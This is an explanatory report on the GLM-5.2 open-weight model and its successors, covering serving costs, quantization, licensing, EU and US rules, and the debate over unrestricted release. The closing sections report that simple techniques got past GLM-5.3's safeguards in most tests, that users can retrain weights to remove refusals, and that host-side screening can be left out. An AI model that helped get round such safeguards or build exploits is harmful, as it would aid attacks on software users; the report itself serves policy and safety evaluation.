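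By default, the buffer holds 4,096 entries per request, which take up about 0.2 GB across all layers. A text of a million tokens also needs 2.8 GB for indexer keys, so the total is about 3 GB on each chip instead of 50 GB. vLLM says this lets a single server with eight H200 chips handle the full context window for the first time. vLLM's speed test used conversations of about 74,000 to 86,000 tokens, so it doesn't show how fast the model runs with a million.

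Main memory also helps when an agent pauses to wait for a command to finish. The conversation's cache sits idle during the pause, and a busy server may delete it to make room for other users. The model must then process the whole conversation again. Ayoub and colleagues simulated 400 coding conversations with realistic pauses on 32 H200 chips. The median wait for the first token was 124.5 seconds when the server deleted idle caches and 22.2 seconds when it moved them to main memory. They consider cache capacity the main constraint on deploying GLM-5.2. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* also says that memory makes the GLM models very hard to serve efficiently.

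### Smaller versions and what they lose

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a smaller set of values. NVIDIA's 4-bit version takes up about 465 GB. It rounds only the routed experts to 4 bits and keeps attention, the shared experts and the first layers at 8 or 16 bits. Since the routed experts contain nearly all the parameters, this saves most of the memory while keeping more precision in the parts that every token uses. A similar version for AMD hardware can run on four MI355X chips.

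DaoCloud tested its 4-bit system on five benchmarks and concluded that quality had not suffered. The system scored 92.9 on GPQA Diamond, slightly above the 91.2 Z.ai reports. But it scored 86.7 percent on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, or 26 of 30 problems, while Z.ai reports 99.2 percent on the 2026 competition. DaoCloud didn't run the 8-bit version under the same settings, so the lower AIME score could be due to the rounding, the settings or chance.

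The company Unsloth publishes much smaller versions for home computers and workstations. Unsloth's *GLM-5.2-GGUF* reports how often each one's most likely next token is correct, which appears to mean that it matches the original model's. Thunder Compute's *How to Run GLM-5.2 Locally with Unsloth* lists the sizes:

| Version | Size | Average bits per parameter | Top token correct |
|---|---|---|---|
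| "1-bit" | about 223 GB | 2.4 | 76.2% |
| "2-bit" | about 245 GB | 2.6 | about 82% |
| "3-bit" | 290 to 360 GB | 3.1 to 3.8 | |

The average number of bits per weight, calculated from the file sizes, is higher than each version's name suggests because Unsloth keeps sensitive layers at higher precision. The 2-bit version needs only a tenth more memory than the 1-bit version and is noticeably closer to the original. Unsloth calls its 4-bit and 5-bit versions "generally lossless".

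A match rate of 76 percent means that the 1-bit version ranks a different token first at about one position in four. Many of these differences are harmless, such as a choice between two synonyms, but over tens of thousands of reasoning tokens some will lead to a different answer. Scores on complete tasks would be more informative. Users on Hugging Face report mixed results. One found that a 3-bit version reasoned endlessly, while another spent four days converting an old program with a 2-bit version made by someone else and was delighted.

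Speed is the other limit. Unsloth got about 21.6 tokens per second from its 1-bit version on a Mac Studio with 256 GB of memory. At that rate, generating the 43,000 tokens of an average task in Artificial Analysis' tests would take 33 minutes, compared with seven through Z.ai's API. A user who ran a 4-bit version on a workstation with two 96 GB NVIDIA cards and 512 GB of main memory got only three tokens per second. The same task would take four hours at that speed. Reading a 12,000-token prompt took more than two and a half minutes. The user considered this unusually slow. The software ignored the MTP layer, according to its log, so the model drafted no tokens ahead.

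### Engines and chips

Most operators use the open-source engines vLLM or SGLang. SemiAnalysis also lists Transformers, KTransformers and Unsloth. For Huawei's Ascend chips, it lists versions of vLLM, SGLang and xLLM. Dell's copy of the model card *GLM-5.2-FP8* lists compatible servers with NVIDIA H200, AMD MI300X and AMD MI355X chips.

Enough memory doesn't guarantee a usable speed. When the software company Fixstars (2026) first put GLM-5.1 on eight H200 chips, the model loaded but ran far too slowly to be practical. DaoCloud cut its time per token from 40 to 17 milliseconds on the same hardware, mostly by adding dummy tokens to new requests. The decode chips processed four tokens per request at each step, one confirmed and three drafted, but a request arriving from prefill had only one, and this mismatch had forced the whole group onto a slower path.

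Z.ai also supports Chinese chips. 凤凰网科技's launch report, *智谱AI开源GLM-5.2* (2026), lists eight makers whose hardware could run the model from launch day: Huawei (Ascend), T-Head, Moore Threads, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, MetaX, Hygon and Biren. The report gives no speeds, context lengths or numbers of chips, so it doesn't show how these chips compare with NVIDIA's. Ascend has the best-documented support.

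The announcement is about inference, or running the finished model. Training is much more demanding. In a common setup, each parameter needs about 16 bytes of memory for the weights, the planned changes to them and the optimizer's records, or about 12,000 GB for the whole model. THUDM's *GLM-5.2 744B-A40B with 256xH100*, a guide to further training with the GLM team's own software, describes how to spread a single copy of the model over 256 NVIDIA H100 chips. This is an example for users and doesn't show which chips Z.ai used to train GLM-5.2, which the company does not appear to have disclosed. Support for chips from eight Chinese makers at launch isn't evidence that Z.ai trained the model on them.

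### Price per token and cost per task

In June 2026, Z.ai charged the same for GLM-5.2 as for GLM-5.1: $1.40 per million input tokens, $0.26 for cached input and $4.40 for output. Ayoub and colleagues cite the same prices in their later comparison. But GLM-5.2 needs more tokens for each task, as Artificial Analysis found at launch:

| Model | Intelligence Index | Output tokens per task | Cost per task |
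|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 51 | 43,000 | $0.46 |
| GLM-5.1 | 40 | 26,000 | $0.25 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43 | 35,000 | $0.31 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 44 | 24,000 | $0.18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | 37,000 | $0.05 |

A task costs 84 percent more on GLM-5.2 than on GLM-5.1, although their token prices are identical. At list price, GLM-5.2's 43,000 output tokens cost $0.19 and GLM-5.1's 26,000 cost $0.11, which accounts for about 8 cents of the 21-cent increase. The rest must come from input, probably because GLM-5.2 takes more steps and resends the growing conversation each time. Even so, Artificial Analysis found no cheaper model at the same level of performance.

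Input matters even more in real programming work. In 219 Claude Code sessions that Ayoub and colleagues examined, the median request from the main agent had 195,000 input tokens and 317 output tokens, and 99.6 percent of the input repeated an earlier request. At Z.ai's prices, such a request would cost about 5 cents with caching and 27 cents without. Output has the highest price per token but would account for less than 3 percent of the cost with caching. The cost of running a coding agent therefore depends mostly on the cached-input price and the share of input that the host actually reads from its cache.

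The number of tokens can also fall without a change in hardware. On Z.ai's private coding benchmark, GLM-5.2 solved 23.4 percent of tasks with about 96,000 output tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 solved 31.4 percent with about 50,000 at its "high" effort setting. Each token takes the same computation on both models, so GLM-5.3 needs roughly half as much decoding per task. GLM-5.2 also has a "high" setting, but it defaults to the more compute-intensive "max".

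### Who can use the open weights

*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* concludes that advanced agent abilities are now available free of charge "to anyone with sufficiently advanced hardware". Most people do not have that hardware. A server with eight H200 chips rents for about $35 an hour on the cloud services in the DEV Community case study. On 31 October, another provider, Spheron, charged from $26.80 an hour, for capacity whose availability varies, to $44.16. Running one server all month costs roughly $20,000 to $32,000. At $35 an hour, the server would have to complete 76 tasks an hour to match the API's average cost of $0.46 per task, which is far more than one person needs.

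Some services charge by the second and shut the server down when it is idle. In the case study, a 20-minute programming session cost about $12, including startup time. This makes occasional private use possible, but it is still expensive compared with the API.

For a large organisation, running the model can be cheaper than paying Z.ai's list prices. Ayoub and colleagues' cluster of 64 H200 chips processed 489,000 input and 6,781 output tokens per second. Renting it costs $173 an hour at their assumed hourly rate of $2.71 per chip. The same traffic would cost about $766 an hour at Z.ai's list prices if 90 percent of the input were cached. The cluster would therefore be cheaper if it were busy more than about 23 percent of the time, excluding the cost of engineers, storage and spare capacity.

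People who can't afford the hardware can still benefit from the open weights, because competing companies can host the same files. Eight did so at launch, including Fireworks, DeepInfra and Baseten. Customers can switch hosts if Z.ai raises its prices or withdraws the model, and hosts can compete on speed. Baseten cites an Artificial Analysis measurement from 22 June in which the first word of the answer took 7.9 seconds to appear. The model spent 7.1 of those seconds reasoning and 0.8 processing the prompt, so even much faster prompt processing would hardly have shortened the wait.

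Hosts running the same model files can still provide different service. Cloudflare compresses the weights and the cache to fit large models into memory, and other hosts shorten the context window. A customer comparing prices also needs to know the precision, the context limit and the discount for cached input.

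## What the MIT license permits and what it leaves out

Companies such as Fireworks and Baseten can sell access to GLM-5.2 without a contract with Z.ai, because Z.ai published the weights under the MIT license. The license is about 170 words long and dates from the 1980s, when the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used it to share software. It leaves open several questions that matter for a language model, such as whether anyone owns the weights and what the developer must disclose about training.

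### The terms applied to weights

The license allows anyone with a copy to "use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" it. For weights, this covers running the model for any purpose, fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples), removing some of its experts, rounding its numbers to save memory, and selling the result. The license requires no fee or registration and has no list of forbidden uses.

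The license's only condition is that anyone who passes on the weights, or a substantial portion of them, must include the license text and the line "Copyright (c) 2026 Zhipu AI".

The MIT license covers "this software and associated documentation files". Weights are tables of numbers, so someone could dispute whether they count as software. Z.ai clearly meant to include them, since it attached the license to the weights. Its later license for GLM-5.3 removes the doubt by listing weights, parameters, configuration files and code, according to the Italian company noze's article *GLM-5.3*.

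Zhipu provides everything "as is", without promising that the model works or that using it won't infringe anyone else's rights. Infringement matters for language models because their training text usually includes other people's copyrighted work. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised, while the High Court in London held that an image model's weights were not an infringing copy of its training photographs. If a court ordered a company to stop using GLM-5.2 on such grounds, the company could not normally recover its losses from Zhipu.

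Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 may be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, meaning that it was trained on their outputs, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the suggestion remains unproven. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit distillation in their terms of use when the aim is to build a competitor, but those terms bind the people who accepted them and would not normally apply to a company that merely downloaded GLM-5.2.

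The MIT license doesn't mention patents. Some lawyers interpret the permission to use and sell as an implied patent license from Zhipu, but this is unsettled. The Apache License 2.0 includes an explicit patent license, which ends if the user sues claiming that the software infringes a patent. Neither license protects users from patents held by third parties. For example, DeepSeek developed both of the attention methods in GLM-5.2, and Zhipu can't license any patents that DeepSeek may have on them.

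The license also has no end date and no clause that lets Zhipu withdraw it. Lawyers generally consider it irrevocable for people who keep to its terms, although the word does not appear in the text and US law on licenses given for free is not entirely clear. A recall would fail in practice anyway, because everyone with a copy may pass it on. On 2 September, about a week after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, noze found 94,403 downloads on Hugging Face. Z.ai can stop distributing a model or choose different terms for the next one, but neither affects the copies people already have.

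### Whether copyright covers weights at all

A copyright license permits acts that copyright would otherwise forbid, but it is unsettled whether copyright covers model weights. US copyright law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. That case concerned a picture that its owner said a machine had made alone. Training software, not a person, calculated the 753 billion weights in GLM-5.2. But Z.ai's engineers chose the training data, architecture and settings, and a court might find enough human creativity in those choices for copyright to apply.

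Whether copyright applies to GLM-5.2 makes little difference to its users, who have permission under the MIT license if it does and need none if it doesn't. Without copyright, only the license's notice requirement would lose its force.

Whether copyright covers a model matters more for restrictive licenses than for MIT. A company that downloaded a model without signing anything could argue that there is no copyright to license, and the developer would then have to prove that the download created a contract. Copyright also matters to companies that keep their fine-tuned models private. Without it, they would depend on trade secret law and their contracts, which protect them much less once a leaked copy has spread.

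### A company that sells its own version

Suppose a company fine-tunes GLM-5.2 on its own collection of contracts, keeps the new weights on its servers, and sells law firms access to the resulting model over the internet.

The MIT license lets a company modify GLM-5.2 and provide the new model's answers to law firms without paying or informing Z.ai. The company doesn't have to publish its weights or training data. It also doesn't have to tell the law firms which model it started from, because the license's notice requirement applies to copies of the software and the firms receive only answers. By contrast, the GNU Affero General Public License requires anyone who runs a modified program as an online service to offer the modified source code to its users.

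If a bank wants to run the model on its own machines, the company has to include Zhipu's notice with the copy it hands over. The company can still forbid the bank to share the fine-tuned weights, because the MIT license lets it add its own terms. It cannot claim Z.ai's endorsement, since the license grants no trademark rights. If the model misreads a contract, the customers' complaint is with the company, which cannot pass it on to Zhipu because the license disclaims Zhipu's liability.

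Several other open-weight models of 2026 have stricter terms. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes a reversal in which Google and Meta have moved to the Apache License while the leading Chinese developers have become more restrictive.

| License | Terms for selling access to a fine-tuned version |
|---|---|
| MIT (GLM-5.2) | No conditions |
| Apache 2.0 (recent Google and Meta models) | No conditions, but anyone who passes on the weights must also mark changed files |
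| GLM-5.3's own license | No conditions for most companies; a security review by Z.ai for the largest |
| Kimi K3's license | A commercial agreement with Moonshot |
| MiniMax M3's license | A commercial agreement above a revenue threshold; some uses prohibited |

The GLM-5.3 license follows the MIT text almost word for word but adds one clause. The clause applies to companies that run a "Model as a Service business", which means giving others access to inference or fine-tuning with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. If such a company and its affiliates together have revenue of more than $10 billion in any twelve consecutive months, the company must pass Z.ai's security review before any commercial use. noze explains that the clause exempts both products that build the model into particular features and services that only forward requests to another host.

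A contracts company with revenue of $50 million would have no obligation to Z.ai under this clause. If a large cloud company bought it, the combined revenue could exceed the threshold, and the same service might then need Z.ai's approval. Brand and Lambert criticise the license for not defining "affiliates", though the Chinese version uses a term that Chinese law defines. Z.ai decides what the review involves, and the only requirement is that it be reasonable.

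Revenue is a poor measure of security risk. Under the clause, a large host with strict controls needs a review, but a small host that never checks its customers does not. The clause could still help, since the largest hosts reach the most users, but it also gives Z.ai bargaining power over the companies most able to compete with its own API.

### Open weights and open source

Z.ai calls GLM-5.2 open source, and the MIT license is a recognised open-source license. Whether the model is open source depends on what counts as its source. For an ordinary program, the source is the code that programmers write and edit. GLM-5.2's weights come from training data and training code, and Z.ai has released only a little of either.

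According to *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, people can download the weights in two precisions and use slime, Z.ai's reinforcement learning software. They can also read the technical report on GLM-5. Z.ai has not released the training texts, the code that filtered them, the tasks and graders for reinforcement learning, or the full recipe for turning GLM-5.1 into GLM-5.2. Its download list also has no base model (the version before post-training), which researchers would need to study what post-training changed.

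The Open Source Initiative, the organisation that approves open-source licenses, published version 1.0 of its *Open Source AI Definition* in October 2024. The definition requires the "preferred form" for modifying a system, which includes the parameters, the code and detailed information about the data. GLM-5.2 meets only part of it:

| Requirement | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Freedom to use, study, modify and share for any purpose | Met by the MIT license |
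| Final parameters | Met, in 16-bit and 8-bit form |
| Code for running the model | Met, through several open-source engines |
| Complete code for training and for preparing the data | Partly met, by the reinforcement learning software |
| Detailed information about all the training data | Not met; the GLM-5 report describes the data only in general terms |

The definition lets a developer withhold texts it has no right to share, but the developer must describe where all the training data came from and how it was selected and processed, in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. GLM-5.2 falls well short of this, as do nearly all well-known open-weight models.

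People who object to calling such models open source compare the weights to a compiled program, which users can run but not really inspect. Without the training data, outsiders cannot find out why the model gives a particular wrong answer, remove a harmful source and retrain, or check for deliberately planted material. Critics also worry that companies will get the reputation and legal advantages of open source without its transparency. The Free Software Foundation goes further than the Open Source Initiative and argues that a machine-learning system is free only if users also get the training data.

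Defenders of the label point out that weights are easier to modify than a compiled program. Most developers adapt a model by fine-tuning it, and Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training an existing model further. Few organisations could afford to repeat the original training even if they had all the data. Copyright and privacy law may also prevent a developer from publishing its training text, so a strict definition could exclude nearly every capable model.

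The GLM-5.2 release gives companies almost everything they need to adapt the model and run it independently, but not enough information for researchers to determine what it was trained on. "Open weights" describes the release more accurately than "open source" because it doesn't imply that everything used to build the model is available.

### What "no regional limits" can mean

Z.ai's model card, quoted by SemiAnalysis, describes the release as having "no regional limits, technical access without borders". The claim has some basis, since the MIT license treats users in every country alike. By contrast, Meta's license for Llama 4, released in 2025, withheld the rights to its multimodal models from companies based in the European Union. Z.ai also published GLM-5.2 within days of the US directive that cut foreign users off from Claude Fable 5, and users can't lose access to a downloaded copy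 in that way.

The MIT license gives only Zhipu's permission, and governments and hosts have their own rules. The US Commerce Department added Zhipu and several subsidiaries to its Entity List in January 2025, saying they were helping China's military modernisation through AI research. Companies must obtain a US government license before they supply a listed company with goods, software or technology covered by US export rules.

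The rule restricts exports to Zhipu, so it does not prohibit an American company from downloading Zhipu's model. But the company might need an export license to give Zhipu unpublished code or technical advice for improving GLM-5.2. It usually wouldn't need one to publish the same improvement for everyone, because US export rules generally don't cover published software. American companies that host the model must refuse customers in countries under broad US sanctions, whatever the model's license permits.

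US restrictions aimed at Chinese models have mostly concerned government use. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems, and several states have banned DeepSeek from official devices. A supplier who wants to use GLM-5.2 in government work has to check whether the relevant rule names one company or covers Chinese developers more broadly. Running the model on American servers stops data from reaching China, but a rule based on the model's origin could still apply.

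Hosts can also add conditions. People who try GLM-5.2 on NVIDIA's website have to accept the company's API Trial Terms of Service. NVIDIA also applies its own Open Model Agreement to the model and lists the MIT license only as additional information. Someone who downloads the weights from Z.ai's page on Hugging Face has to follow only the MIT terms for the model itself.

### The EU AI Act and the 10²⁵ threshold

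The European Union's AI Act regulates developers of general-purpose models, including foreign developers that offer their models in the EU. It gives open-source models a partial exemption. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a license that allows people to use, modify and distribute the model. The exemption doesn't require publishing the training data, so GLM-5.2 can be open source under EU law without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition.

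Under the exemption, a developer does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and customers or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used in training. That summary would provide some of the information that NVIDIA's page lists as "undisclosed".

The exemption doesn't apply to a model with "systemic risk", the act's category for the most capable models. Their developers have to notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs in total. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can place a model trained with less compute in the category for other reasons,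 such as its abilities or number of users.

GLM-5 appears to be a little below the threshold. The estimate of 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs leaves out the extra attention work on long texts during mid-training. If every text had the maximum length for its stage, that work would add about 0.8 × 10²⁴ and bring the total to 8.5 × 10²⁴. The distance to the threshold would then be

10 × 10²⁴ − 8.5 × 10²⁴ = 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs,

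which is enough to train on about six trillion more tokens at short text lengths. GLM-5's whole mid-training used about 1.55 trillion, so an ordinary amount of further training would not have taken GLM-5.2 over the limit. However, reinforcement learning counts too, and so does the computation for generating synthetic training data, according to guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. Z.ai hasn't disclosed either amount. With an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two, GLM-5.2 may be on either side of the line. Because the total is cumulative, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4 are closer to the threshold than GLM-5.2, or further past it.

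The contracts company would probably not take on a model developer's duties. Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A third of the 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs estimated for GLM-5 is about 2.8 × 10²⁴, enough to train on more than ten trillion tokens. Fine-tuning on a collection of contracts uses a tiny fraction of that.

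Z.ai could lose the exemption because of GLM-5.3's license, even if the model is below the threshold. Under the guidelines, an open-source license can include narrow safety restrictions on particular uses, but it can't set limits based on the scale of use or require separate permission for some commercial uses. A security review requirement that depends on revenue would probably disqualify the license.

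### The dispute over unrestricted release

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent "mass concentration of power," according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). If the best models are available only through a few companies, those companies decide who may use them, for what and at what price. Researchers and businesses can also retrain open models and run them on private data, usually at lower cost.

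Open models are useful for computer security too. The German site KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* mentions a maintainer of open-source software who could not use a commercial AI model to analyse a vulnerability in his own program because the provider blocked it. A model running on his own hardware would not have been subject to that block.

The main argument against unrestricted release is that the developer loses control. A company with a closed model can screen requests for signs of hacking or weapons development and shut down accounts. A developer can do neither when users run downloaded weights themselves, and those users can retrain the model to comply with requests it used to refuse. The MIT license explicitly allows modification and makes no exception for safeguards.

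The benefit to attackers depends on what the model can do. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 from February. It also concluded that GLM-5.2's results on safeguards and security were mixed. The UK's AI Security Institute likewise found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on the institute's narrow cyber tasks. By that measure, defenders had about four months after the closed model's release before anyone could modify a model with similar abilities.

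GLM-5.3 then improved sharply on Z.ai's tests of hacking ability, as the company's model page *GLM-5.3* shows:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding vulnerabilities) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting them) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym (tasks solved out of 869, two-hour budget) | 29 | 105 | 216 |

The two GLM models have the same base, so post-training alone more than tripled the number of ExploitGym tasks solved. This is a problem for any safety test done before weights are released, because the test measures the model as published and the license lets others train it further. Most users lack Z.ai's staff, computing power and training tasks, though a government or a well-funded criminal group might have enough.

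Anthropic's researchers tested GLM-5.3 in September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The web host Donweb reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations in April. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so outside confirmation is useful. CAISI provides some, as it also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the same cyber abilities can help defenders.

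Other evidence suggests less danger. On 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, according to Donweb. Lambert believes this weakens the case for banning open models. It is some evidence, but a month is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, particularly when it ran on the attacker's own machine.

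*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI, cites a joint US and UK test in which another open model, Kimi K3, failed to run arbitrary code on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. With their safeguards off, the best closed models did so on an average of about 20 tasks. That result is reassuring about Kimi K3, but it is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4 on the same benchmark in Z.ai's tests, compared with 32.2 for Kimi K3.

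Running GLM-5.3 privately is valuable to an attacker because a commercial provider can detect the activity and close the account. KIberblick underestimates this when it argues that an attacker who can afford the hardware could also pay $20 for a commercial model. The attacker also doesn't need to buy the hardware, because cloud companies rent it by the hour.

GLM-5.2 had weaker exploitation skills than the best closed models of its time, and its release gave many people a useful model they could keep. The argument for caution is much stronger for GLM-5.3. The company can still publish the weights after an unnecessary delay, but it can't undo a harmful release.

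### How Z.ai released its later models

Z.ai accepted part of this argument with GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August but withheld the weights, promising to publish them two weeks later after further safety evaluation, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Z.ai wanted time to test and strengthen its controls. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying weights, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

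Z.ai described three layers of protection: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is part of the weights. The other two run on the host's servers, so someone who downloads the model can leave them out. Baptista and Chen also describe a "trusted access" programme under which Z.ai would offer the most sensitive cyber functions only to verified users, but Z.ai can enforce that rule only on its own service.

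The weights came out on time. KIberblick dates the release to 28 August, exactly two weeks after the announcement, although it also says the promised date had slipped. The noze article gives 25 August, but Unsloth's compressed versions also date from 28 August, which makes the later date more likely. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model with about 321 billion parameters, had appeared under the MIT license a day earlier. Z.ai had not named a license for the main model at launch, and it published the weights under a license with the new $10 billion clause.

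KIberblick notes that outsiders can't judge what the two weeks achieved. Anthropic's tests a month later suggest that any hardening was limited, since simple techniques still got past the safeguards most of the time. The delay did let selected security partners examine the model first, but two weeks is very little time to repair the flaws such a model can find, especially in software that many organisations have to update separately.

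With GLM-5.4, Z.ai has left a longer gap between opening access to the model and releasing its weights. The French AI company Mistral began offering the model from servers in Europe on 2 December, the day the API opened. Mistral presumably received the weights directly from Z.ai. European customers can therefore choose between hosts before the public release, while Z.ai still knows who has the model.

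Willison reports that Z.ai plans to publish the weights of GLM-5.4 "responsibly" after safety hardening. Z.ai had promised a date for GLM-5.3, but its statement on GLM-5.4 gives neither a date nor a license, so developers can't yet tell whether they will receive the broad permissions of GLM-5.2 or the narrower ones of GLM-5.3.
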